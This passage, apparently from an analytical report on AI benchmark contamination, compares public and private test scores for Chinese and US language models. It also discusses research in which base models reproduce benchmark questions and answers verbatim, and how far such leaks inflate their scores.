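Both Chinese models are below the regression line, as they would be if their SWE-bench scores were inflated. But the 95 percent prediction interval is about ±50 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and ±47 for GLM-5.2, so neither residual is unusual. Claude Opus 4.8 is further below the line than either of them. It scores 6 points higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but 17 points lower on PortBench, a reversal too large to be due only to chance in which questions the tests include. Inflation, different strengths and differences in how well each model works with CAISI's software could each produce this reversal.

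CAISI did more than most evaluators to guard against serving faults. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with their developers' recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond and Z.ai's on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. Matching these scores makes a general fault unlikely. A fault that appears only in long, multi-step tasks could still go unnoticed, because GPQA and AIME questions each need just one answer.

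Test settings can affect scores even when nothing is broken. Z.ai recommends a prompt that tells the model how to lay out its answer, and scores on CAISI's mathematics tests were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified also tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, and CAISI attributes this to differences in prompts, software and limits on the length of a run.

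### Objections to the choice of tests and to secrecy

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that expressing the gap as one number hides which abilities the models have. For example, CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gives equal weight to five subjects, including abstract reasoning, which only one of the nine tests, ARC-AGI-2, measures. CAISI's later evaluation of GLM-5.2 has no abstract-reasoning test in its table of results. The lags of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and six months for GLM-5.2 therefore come from different mixes of subjects, and the difference doesn't show that Chinese developers were catching up.

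Using a single ability θ makes this problem worse. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at puzzles gets a middling rating, and adding another puzzle test would lower its rating even though the model hadn't changed.

Secret questions also prevent outsiders from checking the results. Truong, Wang and colleagues write that a public benchmark can tempt developers to train on the test, while a private one requires people to trust whoever runs it. Trust matters here because CAISI is an American government body that compares American models with Chinese ones. Nobody else can rerun PortBench, and CAISI had not yet released a detailed description of the test when it published its DeepSeek results. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the tasks happen to suit some developers' models. They can still check the public part of the evaluation, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored high in CAISI's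 tests.

Later evaluations have not filled the gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking and does not pair a public test with a held-out test of the same skill, so no residual can be calculated. Its overall rating of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, comes from a single public benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4 percent on the same benchmark in CAISI's evaluation two weeks earlier, so even one agency's results can differ by a few points between reports.

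The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may explain Kimi K3's weak results. Distillation could produce a negative residual without any leaked questions if the outputs teach common benchmark skills better than rare ones. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 had become the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. The 6-7 month lag is also not a comparison of public and private scores.

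### Public and private halves of one benchmark

Differences in skill matter much less when a single benchmark has public and private questions of the same kind. Several benchmarks from 2026 have this design, and their public and private scores are strongly correlated. The correlation is about 0.99 for *GreekMMLU* (2026), a test of academic knowledge in Greek, and about 0.97 for *GIM*. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.981 (95 percent interval 0.974 to 0.986) for 208 entries on a leaderboard of small models that choose between given options. On *GIM*, nearly all the gaps between public and private ability are smaller than the standard error of one model's estimate, and no model is a visible outlier in the direction that would suggest inflation.

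A high correlation between public and private scores doesn't rule out inflated public scores. The correlation would stay the same if every public score rose by ten points, and individual models can still have residuals of several points. In the leaderboard study, the two scores didn't always move together. After a change to the training data, the public and private scores of a model with 150 million parameters both fell, but the public score of a model with 32 million parameters rose.

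New benchmarks should show little contamination, because most of the models tested on them finished training before the public questions appeared. The close agreement between public and private scores is therefore most useful as a baseline for later models. Detecting a leak in those models also requires enough public questions. *AusClinBench* has only 30, so if a model gets about 70 percent right on both parts, the difference between its two scores has a 95 percent range of about ±18 points. A leak would have to raise a single model's public score by a lot to be noticeable.

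LLM Stats' *Coding claims vs hard evidence* uses residuals to compare developers' own coding scores for individual models with independent evidence. That evidence combines benchmark results with ratings from a coding arena, so a residual could reflect what voters like about a model's code rather than an exaggerated claim.

### Models that recite the test

The clearest evidence of contamination in recent models comes from their answers, not from a regression. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes "benchmaxxing", which means optimizing for a benchmark without seeing its test questions, from "benchleaking", in which the test questions enter the training data.

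The paper first compares scores on 89 programming tasks with scores on edited versions of the same tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. Those drops could come from familiarity with the original tasks, but the edits may also have made the tasks harder. With only two models and no reference set, we can't tell how far the score of a model that had never seen the originals would drop.

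The researchers next looked for knowledge that a model could only have gotten from the test. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, hidden tests check the model's work. The researchers counted the tasks where a model stated a rule from those tests that appeared neither in its instructions nor in anything it had read while working. An automatic judge found such statements in 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and in 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the researchers asked each model to list its instructions, the figures were 34 of 66 and 6 of 66.

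Some of these rules may be good guesses. In a task that asks for a harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, but music textbooks also give standard ranges. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker that is harder to explain as guessing. They edited a task file to contradict the hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 still followed the hidden rule. A model relying on general skill should follow the new instructions, so this behavior suggests exposure to the test, or to something very close to it. The experiment doesn't show how many points the model gained.

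The evidence of exposure is even stronger for base models. The researchers gave four models a few solved examples and a question from a benchmark, then let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, often in their original order and with the official answers. In one case it reproduced a spelling mistake. None of this text was in its input. The table shows the share of each test that the models reproduced, counting only complete matches of question and answer.

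| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

The WinoGrande figures probably don't indicate leaks. That benchmark consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model can produce one from the other, and all four models have about the same rate. On the other benchmarks, neither specialization nor training on similar questions could explain word-for-word copies on this scale. A low rate is less informative, because a model may have trained on reworded questions or memorized more than it reproduces.

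To estimate the effect on scores, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counts every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's score across 20 benchmarks then falls from 85.2 to 68.6 percent, which moves it from first place to last. MiMo-V2.5-Base loses 5.0 points, and the other two models lose 1.5 and 1.3. These losses overstate how much the models gained from having seen the questions, because a model could have answered some of them correctly anyway.

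Counting reproduced questions as wrong could greatly overstate the effect of the leak. On GSM8K, it lowers ERNIE's score from 91.2 to 17.2 percent. But those 17.2 points come from the 19.9 percent of questions that ERNIE did not reproduce, so it got about 86 percent of these right, compared with about 92 percent of the reproduced ones. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the two figures are about 97 and 99 percent. If the questions it did not reproduce were new to it and as hard as the others, the leak added only about 5 points on GSM8K and 1 or 2 on OpenBookQA.

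That assumption is doubtful, since a model that has trained on four-fifths of a test has probably seen the rest. ERNIE's GSM8K score could therefore be inflated by anywhere from a few points to most of the 74 points that the correction removes. Testing ERNIE on new GSM8K-style questions and comparing it with models that reproduce almost none of the benchmark, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, would narrow this range.
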